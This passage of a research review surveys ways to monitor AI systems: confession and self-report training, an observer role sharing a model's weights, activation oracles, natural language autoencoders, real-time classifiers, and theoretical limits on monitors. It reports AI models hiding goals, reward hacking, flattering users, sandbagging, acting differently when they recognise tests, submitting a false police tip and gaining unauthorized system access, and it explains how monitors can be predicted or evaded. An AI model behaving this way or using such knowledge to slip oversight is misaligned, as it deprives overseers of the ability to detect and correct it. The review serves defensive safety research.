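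Tiny differences in training were enough to change how often a model admitted its failures. The researchers restored one half-trained model exactly and continued its training ten times, changing only the randomness in its later attempts. In the most extreme case, the ten resulting models admitted between 11% and 88% of their failures. Use of a polite phrase varied just as widely when training did not tie it to any rule, but became almost perfectly consistent once the researchers tied it to a visible cue. Honesty about failure therefore seems to be one of many habits that vary between training runs when training does not tie them to a rule. Smaller tests on Gemma and Phi models did not show such a large spread.

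### Rewarding confessions

If honesty drifts because nothing rewards it, a developer can reward it, as Joglekar and colleagues do in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025). According to the summary in *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026), the model writes a separate confession after its main answer, and training scores the confession's honesty independently of the task.

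It matters that a model's confession is scored separately from its work on the task. Suppose a model cheats and earns one point because the grader doesn't notice. If the model lost that point by admitting it, training would discourage confessing. With separate scores, the model keeps the point and can earn another for confessing. The drawback is that the confession score does nothing to discourage the cheating.

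Dietz and colleagues report that the method missed few cases of misconduct. However, a grader still has to determine whether each confession is true, and one that cannot tell will reward whatever sounds plausible. The model also reports on work that the conversation presents as its own, a setup that produces self-attribution bias. In Feng and colleagues' coding experiments, rewarding honest reports directly could restore them only while the model still sometimes produced some to reward.

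Feng and colleagues instead penalize the model for drifting from its starting behavior on failed attempts. On the arithmetic puzzles, this reduced the standard deviation between training runs from 18.9 percentage points to 8.9. The penalty preserves whatever honesty the model began with, so it is of little use if the model was evasive from the start. It also reduced task accuracy somewhat in the smallest models.

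### Teaching honesty by example

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, use examples instead of a reward. They trained GPT-4.1 on 385 factual questions, each of which appears twice:

1. In one copy, the assistant answers correctly. In the other, it gives a false answer.
2. The user asks whether the answer was true.
3. The assistant says honestly whether it was.

The researchers then gave the model hidden goals unrelated to factual questions. In one task, it had to book only American Airlines flights, even though they cost far more, and keep this secret from the user. The original GPT-4.1 always denied having a hidden goal. The trained model nearly always reported its hidden goal, and when it had none, it falsely reported one at most 1% of the time. Its F1 score, which combines the share of hidden goals it reported with the share of its reports that were true, rose from 0 to 0.98.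 Further questioning revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task.

The model had to learn to make the mistakes as well as admit them. When the researchers trained it only to admit false answers already in the conversation, most of the benefit disappeared. Most of it also disappeared when they used questions the model was confidently wrong about and trained it to confess according to the facts. Training it to confess according to its own mistaken beliefs restored much of the benefit. The method thus appears to teach a model to report what it believes is true, which is what a self-monitor should do.

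It has several weaknesses:

- **The goals were in the prompt.** The model only had to repeat text it could read. A goal that it picked up in training might influence its actions without the model being able to describe it.
- **Confession meant disobedience.** The prompt had told the model to keep the secret. In a separate test, training reduced how often the model followed the developer's instructions over a user's conflicting ones, from 72% to 61%. Some of the apparent honesty may be a weaker habit of obeying such instructions.
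- **The wording of the question mattered.** The model admitted having a secret objective much more readily than it admitted doing harm.
- **Its conduct did not improve.** It pursued the hidden goals as successfully as before.

A third method trains agents to report while they work. In *Training Agents to Self-Report Misbehavior* (2026), Bruce Lee, Chen Yueh-Han and Tomek Korbak gave agents a tool for reporting their own scheming, the covert pursuit of goals their developers do not want. According to Golchin and Wetter, this reduced undetected scheming more than comparable external monitors did. They object that such training teaches a model to use the tool but does not directly target its willingness to use it. This objection seems too strong, because their 16% figure comes from models without this training. A more basic limit is that an agent must recognize its plan as scheming before it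 can report it.

### False and suppressed confessions

Models sometimes confess to traits they don't have, so a confession alone doesn't prove that a model has the trait. *Did you lie?* (2026) tested ordinary models for traits that nobody had trained into them, such as inventing citations. Llama-3.3-70B falsely confessed to four of these traits on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, while two Qwen models did so on no more than 2.5%. If 10 out of 100 models had a trait and always admitted it, and the other 90 falsely confessed 20% of the time, there would be 10 true confessions and 18 false ones. Only about 36% of the confessions would be true.

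Training can also suppress confessions. For *AuditBench* (2026), researchers gave models hidden behaviors such as flattery or secret political loyalties, then trained the models not to admit them. The models confessed less often, even on prompts not used in that training. A low confession rate may therefore mean either that a model has no hidden behaviors or that it was trained not to admit them.

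Information that a model has learned to withhold may still be recoverable. Dietz and colleagues worked with a version of Llama-3.3-70B that other researchers had trained to exploit fictional preferences of its graders and never report doing so. When asked to review its own responses, it reported none of the exploits. They then trained a small set of additional weights, switched on only after the model has answered, to write an honest review. With these weights on, the model flagged 96.6% of the responses that exploited a preference and wrongly flagged 4.7% of those that didn't. An ordinary copy of Llama-3.3-70B, which had not been trained on the preferences and had only the text to judge from, flagged 46.1% of the exploiting responses.

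## Do external monitors see more or less than self-monitors?

A self-monitor has better access to the process it monitors than an external monitor does, but is less independent of it. Access alone does not guarantee better monitoring. In the most direct comparison so far, asking a model about its own conduct worked less well than showing the transcript to a different model. After researchers trained the first model to answer such questions accurately, it did better on average than any external monitor they tested.

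### The semantic gap

The same trade-off arose in computer security two decades ago. An intrusion detection system looks for signs that an attacker has broken into a computer. If it runs on that computer, it can inspect programs, files and memory, but an attacker who takes over the computer can disable it or feed it false data. If it runs elsewhere on the network, it is harder to attack, but it can inspect only the traffic going in and out of the computer.

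Garfinkel and Rosenblum (2003), in *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection*, proposed a way to get most of both advantages. They ran the monitored computer as a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a real one, and put the detection system outside it. The software layer that runs virtual machines provides three things:

- **Isolation:** Programs inside the virtual machine cannot alter the detection system.
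- **Inspection:** The detection system can read all of the virtual machine's memory, processor registers and device state.
- **Interposition:** The layer can step in when a program attempts certain operations, such as changing a particular register.

Garfinkel and Rosenblum argue that the virtual machine monitor is simple enough to build correctly, since some versions had only about 30,000 lines of code. That brings it closer to Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be small enough to test completely. It can also pause the virtual machine if the detection system crashes. When a detection system crashes on the computer it protects, the computer usually keeps running without it.

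But a monitor outside the computer sees its memory only as a mass of numbers. Security researchers call the difference between these numbers and their meaning the "semantic gap". If the detection system ran on the computer itself, it could get a list of running programs from the operating system. Because it runs outside, it has to know where the operating system stores that list, how long each record is and which bytes hold a program's name.

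Garfinkel and Rosenblum's detection system interprets the bytes in memory using knowledge of how the operating system organizes them. An attacker who controls the operating system could exploit this, for example by removing a program's record from the list of running programs while keeping the program running. The detection system would then read every byte correctly and still get the wrong list. Checks that assume less about the operating system, such as searching all of memory for known malicious code, would still work.

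A developer can easily isolate an external monitor from a language model by copying the model's activations to another machine, where the model cannot change them. The activations are harder to interpret than the state of an operating system. People designed the operating system and know its layout, but nobody designed the way a model represents information, so an external monitor has to learn to interpret the activations. A self-monitor might have an advantage because it runs on the weights that already use them.

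### Training an observer

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* tests whether it does. The researchers added the observer role to Qwen3.6-27B and kept its questions and answers out of the assistant's context, so that consulting the observer would not affect the assistant's later replies. They trained it in two stages:

1. **Learning to answer questions.** In half the examples, the observer saw a user's prompt and predicted something about the reply, such as its opening words. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the correct answers after reading five sampled replies. In the other half, the researchers gave the assistant a hidden instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and the observer answered questions about the resulting reply without seeing the instruction.
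2. **Learning to reason first.** The observer predicted how often the assistant would behave in a certain way if someone edited the prompt. The reward was 1 − (p − y)², where p is the predicted rate and y is the rate in fresh samples. If y is 20%, a prediction of 30% earns 0.99 and a prediction of 90% earns 0.51. Other questions asked the observer to pick out the assistant's likely behavior from descriptions based on other models' replies.

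During both stages, the researchers also trained the assistant to keep producing the same kind of output as the original model.

They then tested the observer on five kinds of misconduct that had not been part of its training:

| Test | What the monitor has to detect | How the researchers know | Cases | Observer's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | The model changed its view of a moral dispute to agree with the user | It usually gives the opposite view when the user states no opinion | 1,500 | 0.863 |
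| Harm pressure | The model gave an answer it did not believe because the user mentioned a harmful purpose | It usually answers differently without the harmful purpose | 146 | 0.814 |
| Reward hacking | A proposed step would game an impossible coding test | GPT-5.5 reviewed the full runs | 40 | 0.985 |
| WeirdChat | The model falsely claimed to have run code or to be human | Other models judged the replies | 400 | 0.984 |
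| Value leakage | An estimate would shift if, for example, a charity donation depended on it | They sampled many estimates with and without the donation | 262 | 0.890 |

The average scores were as follows:

| Monitor | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Assistant given similar training, with no separate role | 0.877 |
| Assistant trained to be honest in general | 0.864 |
| GLM-5.3, a larger model, reading the transcript | 0.828 |
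| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Original Qwen model reading the transcript in a fresh conversation | 0.793 |
| Original Qwen model answering a follow-up question | 0.776 |
| Inkling-Small, a larger model trained on the observer's data | 0.684 |
| Nemotron 3 Super, a larger model trained on the observer's data | 0.647 |

An external monitor's accuracy depends heavily on whether the transcript contains the evidence. GLM-5.3 had an AUROC of 0.995 on the WeirdChat test, where the transcript often contains evidence of the lie, such as a claim to have run code with no sign that the code ran. It scored only 0.697 on 400 of the sycophancy transcripts, because a reply that agrees with the user does not reveal what the model would have said to someone else. The observer's largest gains were on sycophancy and value leakage, where the monitor has to know what the model would have done in other circumstances.

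The original model was worse at detecting sycophancy when it read the transcript in a fresh conversation (AUROC 0.608) than when it answered a follow-up question (0.754), even though a fresh conversation is the usual remedy for self-attribution bias.

### Does the advantage come from shared weights?

The researchers take the poor scores of Inkling-Small and Nemotron as evidence that sharing the assistant's weights helps. Both models are larger than Qwen3.6-27B and were trained on the same examples, but neither could use the assistant's processing.

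This evidence is weaker than the gap suggests. GLM-5.3 had no training on the observer's data, yet it did far better than the two external models that had. Something other than the lack of shared weights must therefore be holding them back. One possibility is the answer format. On half of the value-leakage test, Inkling-Small never put 95% of its probability on the permitted answers, the threshold the researchers had set for a usable response. The paper also gives no scores for the two models before training, so it is unclear whether the training helped or harmed them. (An appendix gives Inkling-Small's best mean as 0.663, not 0.684, but the difference does not affect the argument.)

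Even if shared weights do help, the observer may be simulating the assistant rather than inspecting any internal states, as a model can when it predicts its own answers. Another model might have judged a moral dispute differently in the first place, so it would be worse at simulating the assistant's view of it. The researchers leave open whether their method produces introspection or only a good model of the assistant's behavior. The distinction hardly matters for catching sycophancy, but a monitor that predicts typical behavior could miss the rare cases where a model behaves differently.

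The observer also lost its lead when the monitors had to reason and state a probability, scoring 0.823 to GLM-5.3's 0.822. The second stage of training had raised the observer's score in this format from 0.719, but it was still well below the 0.907 it scored without reasoning. The researchers suspect that the format caused most of this drop. Without reasoning, they read the exact probability that the model assigned to each answer, whereas a written figure such as "20%" is coarser. A developer who wants a self-monitor to explain its verdicts may therefore have to give up much of its advantage.

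### Side effects and limits

Training the observer made the assistant easier for other methods to monitor. The mean AUROC for follow-up questions rose from 0.776 to 0.892, close to the observer's 0.899 on the new assistant. GLM-5.3's AUROC rose only from 0.828 to 0.848. This smaller gain suggests that most of the improvement in follow-up questions did not come from more revealing transcripts, but the researchers could not determine the cause.

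The training also changed the assistant that the observer had learned to describe. In new samples for 120 training prompts, 70% of the answers about predicted behavior still applied, but only 34% of the answers about replies with hidden traits did. The observer's score barely fell, but a developer who kept training the assistant would need to keep updating the observer.

Several limits make the headline result provisional:

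- **One model:** The researchers trained an observer only for Qwen3.6-27B.
- **Small test sets:** The reward-hacking test has 20 bad cases and 20 good ones, which make 400 pairs. An AUROC of 0.985 means that the observer ranked about six of those pairs wrongly, so a few different cases could change the score noticeably.
- **No chain of thought:** The assistant wrote no reasoning in the test transcripts. External monitors do much better when they can read a model's reasoning, so GLM-5.3 might have closed some of the gap.
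- **No hidden objectives:** The researchers did not test models that someone had trained to pursue a secret goal. Such training could affect the observer as well, because it shares the assistant's weights.

The paper recommends against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, because the assistant could learn to evade the observer. A developer who follows this advice can use the observer to find misconduct but has to correct it with some other training signal.

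### Activation oracles

An external monitor can avoid relying on the transcript by reading activations. A probe does this for one question fixed in advance, whereas an activation oracle accepts any question in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, describe how it works:

1. Run the monitored model on some text and record its activations at one layer.
2. Write a question for the oracle, with a placeholder for each recorded activation, such as "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?"
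3. As the oracle processes the question, add each recorded activation to the oracle's own activation at the matching placeholder.
4. Let the oracle answer in words.

The recorded activation may be much larger or smaller than the oracle's own, so step 3 rescales it. If h is the oracle's activation at the placeholder and v is the recorded one, the new value is

h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

where ‖h‖ is the length of h. For example, if h is (3, 4), its length is 5. If v is (0, 10), the formula shortens it to (0, 5) before adding it, which gives (3, 9). Only the direction of v affects the result.

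Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracle on about a million examples. In these, it answered questions about a model's instructions, classified texts, and predicted the words just before or after the recorded activations. Training took only ten hours of processor time for an 8-billion-parameter model.

The oracles were tested on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. In one test, the model hinted at a word such as "moon" but never said it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On two of the three kinds of secret, the oracle also matched or beat the best method that had no access to the internals.

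But the oracle was not trained to express uncertainty, so it often answers when it has little evidence. In the secret-word test, it gave nearly four wrong answers for every right one. A developer who did not already know the word could not tell from the oracle's wording which answers to believe. This is another example of the semantic gap, but here the interpreter is a neural network that can produce a fluent answer with no basis in the activations.

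A correct answer may not show that an activation oracle found anything beyond the text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that, in which case it would only be monitoring the transcript indirectly.

To rule this out, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on facts about 100 invented people, then recorded the models' activations as they read only "My name is" and a name. The oracles for three open models answered about 14% of questions about the person correctly, up from about 5% without oracle training, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. Some information must therefore have come from the model, not the text. But the open models themselves answered more than 80% of the questions correctly when asked directly. If a model is willing to answer, asking it can reveal far more than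 reading its activations from outside.

In the observer study, the oracle was the most accurate in one comparison, which tested predicting features of a reply before the assistant had written it. The oracle was right 71% of the time, the observer 63% and GLM-5.3 48%. The oracle's training had included predicting replies, so this may reflect practice as much as better access.

### Natural language autoencoders

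Training an oracle requires questions whose answers researchers already know. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) avoids this requirement by using two copies of the monitored model. The verbalizer turns an activation into a written explanation, and the reconstructor tries to recover the activation from that explanation alone. Training rewards both copies for making the recovered activation close to the original.

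The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (reconstruction error / error from always guessing the average activation)

If guessing the average gives an error of 100 and the reconstructor's error is 30, the fraction of error removed is 0.7. The trained systems reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

This score does not directly reward true or even readable explanations, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To keep the text readable, the researchers started by training both copies on summaries written by Claude and penalized the verbalizer for drifting too far. They found little sign of a code, since paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse.

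False details are a more serious problem because they can help with reconstruction. After reading a passage about Korean historical records, the system named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. The name was wrong but related to the right subject, so it could still help the reconstructor find the right activation. Removing true claims from explanations hurt reconstruction more than removing false ones did, but the difference was too noisy to identify which claims were false. The researchers trust broad themes more than details and give more weight to claims that recur across neighboring tokens.

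External monitors can check claims about the text by reading it, but not claims about what the model was "thinking". In one test, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a problem whose answer was 491. Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. Explanations of the model's internal processing suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the calculator, and a separate technique for tracing its computation supported this. The explanations also mentioned deception, but only at the point where the model wrote the answer, so the researchers did not conclude that it had planned to deceive.

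The reconstructor allows a further check, because it can turn an edited explanation back into an activation. When Opus 4.6 was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit", the researchers changed the explanation to describe a mouse and added the resulting difference to the model's activations. The rhyme changed about half the time. So an external tool can have a partial version of the two-way causal connection that reflection researchers built into the system itself.

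Anthropic's research summary *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the method found signs that Claude suspected it was being tested in 16% of transcripts from a coding safety evaluation, although Claude never wrote this down. In ordinary use, the figure was below 1%. In a separate exercise, auditors tried to find the hidden motivation of a deliberately misaligned model. Those with autoencoders succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for those without.

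The method writes hundreds of tokens about every activation, so running it on everything takes too much computation. At 300 tokens each, explaining one activation for every token of a 2,000-token transcript would take 600,000 tokens. The method is better suited to investigating a few suspicious moments, with its findings checked by other methods.

### Monitoring real systems

A monitor also has to cover the right events and respond in time. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes four kinds of unintended action: exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting around a data restriction, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the cases to have had minimal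 impact.

In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model did this on July 18, while inventing and carrying out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The police criticized Anthropic for taking two months to tell them, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

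Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) recounts that the model claimed to have seen someone matching the description, but the page contained no description. Anyone who compared the tip with the page could have seen that the claim had no basis, without access to the model's activations. But a monitor that only checked the action against the model's instructions might have cleared it, because the instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not forms in general.

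An external search can also miss cases because it isn't given all the relevant transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four more serious cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during security tests. A search of about 141,000 transcripts had found three of them. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that the search had overlooked. Staff noticed the omission only when they were collecting material for an outside evaluator, seven months after the incident.

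Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts in two steps. It first filtered for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude then reviewed those and found no further cases of similar severity, although a Claude reviewer may share flaws with the Claude models it checks.

In all four cases, Claude's instructions stated that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it. A self-monitor would have started from the same false premise, as would an external monitor that trusted the transcript. A program that watched the network connection would not have depended on the instructions.

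Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an external monitor that works in real time. A classifier looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an action, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This is much faster than searching old transcripts, but the classifier covers only certain kinds of misconduct. The model that sent the false tip was supposed to be using the web, so its internet access would not have been unexpected. According to Bot Mutiny, by the time Anthropic published the October report, it had switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behavior.

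The table compares the main options. The costs are those of running each monitor, except where training is mentioned.

| Monitor | Access | Independence | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up question to the assistant | Full context and activations | Very low: same weights, context and role | Low: a short reply that reuses earlier processing | Repeats or excuses its own false claim |
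| Same model in a fresh conversation | Only the text the developer copies | Low: same weights | Moderate: the model reads the transcript again | Has the same blind spots as the assistant |
| Trained observer | Full context and activations | Low: same weights, but separate training | Low per question, after extra training | Describes an outdated version of the assistant |
| External transcript monitor | Text only | High if another developer built it | Moderate to high: a second model reads everything | Misses influences that leave no trace in the text |
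| Activation oracle | Selected activations | Partial: separate reader, usually built from the same model | Low to moderate per question, after training | Gives a confident wrong guess |
| Natural language autoencoder | One activation at a time | Partial: separate copies of the same model | Very high: hundreds of tokens per activation | Invents details that fit the theme |
| Real-time action classifier | Proposed actions and signs of network access | High if the agent cannot alter it | Runs throughout the task | Ignores misconduct outside its categories |

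## Can any monitor be trusted against a highly capable process?

A short proof shows that no monitor can be right about every possible process, but an imperfect monitor can still be useful. Developers can limit how long a process runs, let the monitor block some harmless actions, or accept a known rate of misses. However, they measure that rate in tests, and a highly capable process may behave differently when it recognizes a test.

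### The diagonal argument

The proof is a diagonal argument, a method that logicians and computer scientists use to show that some tasks have no general solution. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, apply it to a monitor that decides whether an AI agent may install a change to itself. In a simplified version, a good program outputs 1 and a bad program outputs 0. The argument has five premises:

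1. The monitor always finishes, and either accepts or rejects the program.
2. The program can run the monitor.
3. The program can give the monitor its own code to judge.
4. The program has time to wait for the verdict and then act.
5. The monitor accepts every good program and rejects every bad one.

Suppose someone writes a program that runs the monitor on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the verdict predicts. If the monitor accepts, the program outputs 0, so the monitor has let a bad program through. If the monitor rejects, the program outputs 1, so the monitor has blocked a good one. The monitor is wrong either way, which contradicts the last premise. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that programs can use their own code in this way in any general-purpose programming language.

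Developers can avoid this outcome by making one of the premises false, for example by hiding the monitor so that the process cannot run it. Moser and colleagues point out that the troublesome program still exists, so the monitor is still fallible, but a process that cannot see the monitor may never find that program. The protection weakens over time, because each verdict helps the process learn to predict the next one. A self-monitor is especially hard to hide because the process runs on the same weights and may be able to predict the verdict by considering the question the monitor would ask.

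Randomness makes a monitor's verdicts harder to predict, but it cannot guarantee that the monitor is reliable on every program. Suppose a monitor used coin flips and gave the right verdict at least two-thirds of the time on every program. A developer could run it on every possible sequence of flips and take the majority verdict, which would always be right. The diagonal argument rules out any procedure that is always right, so no such monitor exists.

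Another way is to give the monitor more time than the process. If a process has to finish within a million steps, the monitor can run it for a million steps and see what it does. The process cannot run this monitor and still finish in time. But there is no reliable shortcut, as Pérez-Acle (2026) shows with eight monitors in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*. For each monitor, he generated programs designed to do the opposite of its verdict, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The monitor that ran the program to the limit was always right, while the other seven, including one that stopped halfway, were wrong at every limit. Pérez-Acle also proves that a monitor that is always right needs about as much memory as the programs it judges, so a monitor with much less memory than the process cannot use this method.

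A monitor that consults a person falls outside the theorem, because the process cannot run a person as part of its own code. This does not show that people are reliable monitors.

### Rice's theorem and what survives it

Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the limit to almost any rule about behavior. If a property depends only on what a program does, not on how its code is written, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has the property.

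The proof in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) starts from the fact that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop (the halting problem). *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) uses the same construction for harm. For any harmless program T, it constructs a larger program that runs T and then harms people. The larger program does harm only if T stops, so a perfect detector of harmful programs would solve the halting problem.

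Under the theorem, a monitor can still be right about a particular program. If a rule forbids an action, a monitor can catch every violation by watching until it happens, but it cannot identify every program that obeys the rule. Pérez-Acle's example is a program that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and breaks the rule if it finds one. It is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which he describes as an open problem. Running it for a million steps produced no violation, but did not settle whether the program is safe.

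A bounded check tests only whether a program breaks the rule within a fixed number of steps. This works well on ordinary programs. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, of which about 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest unsafe programs, a check of 8 steps missed 30.2%, and a check of 32 steps missed 0.2%. Checks of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe programs of any length. But nobody had written these programs to evade the check, and a program that waits until after the step limit to break the rule will pass.

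Repeated bounded checks can also make an agent worse, even without any attempt to evade them. In an example adapted from Moser and colleagues, an agent can do ten tasks, but all too slowly to beat the test's time limit, so it scores 0. An update then lets it do one task quickly but stops it from doing another. The score rises to 1, so the monitor accepts the update, although the agent can now do only nine tasks. After five such updates, the score is 5 and the agent can do only five tasks. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the test with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss.

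A cautious check rejects anything it cannot show to be safe. For example, eBPF, which lets people add programs to the core of an operating system, admits only those that its verifier can prove safe. A correct verifier never admits an unsafe program, but it blocks some safe ones. Pérez-Acle measured this loss on very small machines, using a crude rule that rejected any machine containing the forbidden action, even in a part that could never run. The rule admitted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states and 47.3% of those with five.

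### What a monitor can enforce by watching and halting

Many monitors do not analyze code at all. They watch a process and stop it when it is about to break a rule. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties. This term has a technical meaning. A rule is a safety property if it meets these conditions:

- Each run obeys or breaks the rule regardless of what happens in other runs.
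- Every run that breaks the rule does so after a finite number of steps.
- Nothing the process does afterwards can undo the violation.

The conditions follow from the monitor's limits. It observes only one run, cannot observe the run's future steps, and must stop the process at a definite moment.

| Rule | Can the monitor enforce it exactly? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Never send a message after reading a file | Yes | The monitor can stop the process just before it sends the message |
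| Every customer who pays eventually gets the service | No | The service could always still come later |
| No user waits more than 1,000 steps | Yes | Halting the process also stops the count |
| No user waits more than 60 seconds | No | This is a safety property, but the monitor cannot stop the clock |
| Published text does not depend on a secret | No | The answer depends on what would happen in other runs |

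A monitor can sometimes enforce a stricter rule instead. It could prevent leaks by never letting the process read the secret, but this would also block harmless uses of the secret.

Stating a rule correctly can be harder than enforcing it. To block messages after a process reads a file, the designer has to identify every way of sending a message, and Schneider warns that some may lie deep inside the system. Theory relativity therefore applies to external monitors too, since they can stop only what their rules have terms for.

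*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends the result to monitors that allow or block an AI agent's actions. In one example, an assistant handles email and payments. A monitor can enforce a daily limit on payments to each recipient by keeping a running total. It can also try to stop the assistant from emailing personal information to people not on an approved list. Both rules are safety properties, but the second requires a language model or similar judge to recognize personal information, so its guarantee is only as good as that judge.

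Some kinds of AI misconduct show up only when someone compares runs. Sandbagging is an example, since a single poor answer does not show that the model could have done better. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, gives the highest score that any monitor can get from one transcript:

**best balanced accuracy = ½ + ½ × TV**

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of bad transcripts the monitor blocks and the share of good ones it approves. Total variation distance (TV) measures how much the good and bad transcripts differ as groups, from 0 if they look identical to 1 if they never overlap. If TV is 0.4, no monitor, however capable, can have a balanced accuracy above 70%.

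Xu tested nine language models on transcripts in which an assistant gave a user a personal detail that might have come from another user's record. When leaked details looked just like correct ones, the models scored about 50%, the best possible score. When every leaked detail was of the wrong kind, such as a blood type given as a delivery address, a 20-line program scored 100%, but the models averaged 60.9%. In a related comparison, telling the models what to check raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8%.

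The monitors needed another run to detect leaks that looked correct. Asking them to imagine one left them at 50.4%. They reached 90.0% when Xu actually repeated the request with the other users' data changed and gave them a rule for comparing the results. The models included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which are well behind today's best. Newer models would probably make better use of the available evidence, but the limit set by that evidence would stay the same.

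A monitor can get closer to the ceiling if it knows how the process usually behaves. This may explain why the observer in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* succeeded with sycophancy.

### What a clean test record supports

A monitor that relies on judgment has to earn trust through its record. Suppose its true miss rate is p and developers test it on n planted violations. If the trials are independent, it has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of catching them all. The highest miss rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

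**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n**

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if a monitor catches all 300 planted violations, developers can be 95% confident that it misses no more than about 1%. To support a bound of 0.1%, they need about 3,000 trials with no misses. A single miss in 300 raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

The trials also have to resemble the violations the monitor will encounter in use. Three hundred rewordings of the same planted backdoor are closer to one trial than to 300. Ray points out that blocking an action changes what the agent does next. Error rates measured without blocking may therefore not hold once the monitor starts blocking actions.

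Even a small gap in a monitor's coverage matters if the monitored process acts often. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) considers a monitor that covers 99% of the ways a system can affect the outside world. If each action independently has a 1% chance of falling outside that coverage, the chance that at least one of 100 actions does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A process that had discovered the gap could use it every time.

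Developers can also use known violations to set the monitor's threshold, a technique called conformal calibration. Suppose they have suspicion scores for 99 known violations. If a new violation is of the same kind, there is a 1 in 100 chance that it scores lower than all of them. A monitor that blocks everything scoring at least as high as the lowest known violation should therefore miss about 1% of new ones. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses conformal techniques to get formal guarantees for overseeing systems that may be more capable than their overseers. However, the threshold may be so low that the monitor blocks nearly everything. Ray also shows that the guarantee does not hold against an adversary that can change how its actions look to the monitor.

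### Tests that the process recognizes

The 3/n rule applies to tests of the process as well as tests of its monitor, but only if the process behaves the same way in tests as in use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks, recognizes 90% of tests as tests, and behaves perfectly whenever it recognizes one. It would misbehave in only 0.5% of test tasks and have a 22% chance of completing 300 of them without misconduct. If it did, the developer would conclude that it misbehaves in at most 1% of tasks, a fifth of the true rate. If the model recognized every test, more testing would not help.

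Frontier models are fairly good at recognizing tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell 413 transcripts of evaluations from 333 transcripts of real use. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 at the top. The newest model scored highest within each of the three families of closed models (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google).

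These scores measure an ability that models may not use unless someone asks, so the researchers treat them as an upper limit on how often a model would notice a test by itself. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) similarly notes that asking a model about a conversation does not show whether it recognized the test while it was answering. By contrast, *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats how often models mention a test as a lower bound on how often they recognize one, because a model may recognize a test without writing that down.

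The evidence that models act on this recognition is mixed. The specification-gaming paper cites an experiment in which Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations to suppress its stated awareness of being tested. In some cases, the model then became more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites Sheshadri and colleagues, who tested 25 models for a compliance gap, meaning a difference in how readily a model goes along with requests when it seems to be under observation. Only 5 had a gap of more than 1%. The paper also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that stated awareness had little effect on behavior.

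A small average effect is reassuring about everyday behavior but less so about rare misconduct, because a gap of one percentage point is as large as the miss rate that 300 clean trials are supposed to rule out. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that at least one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

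Believing that a situation is a test can also make a model behave worse, because its actions then seem to have no consequences. In the four Anthropic security tests that accidentally reached real systems, Claude's instructions had said that everything was simulated. Test results can therefore make a model's behavior look better or worse than it would be in real use. Li and colleagues recommend reporting how easily each test can be recognized as a test alongside its results.

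### Weaker models overseeing stronger ones

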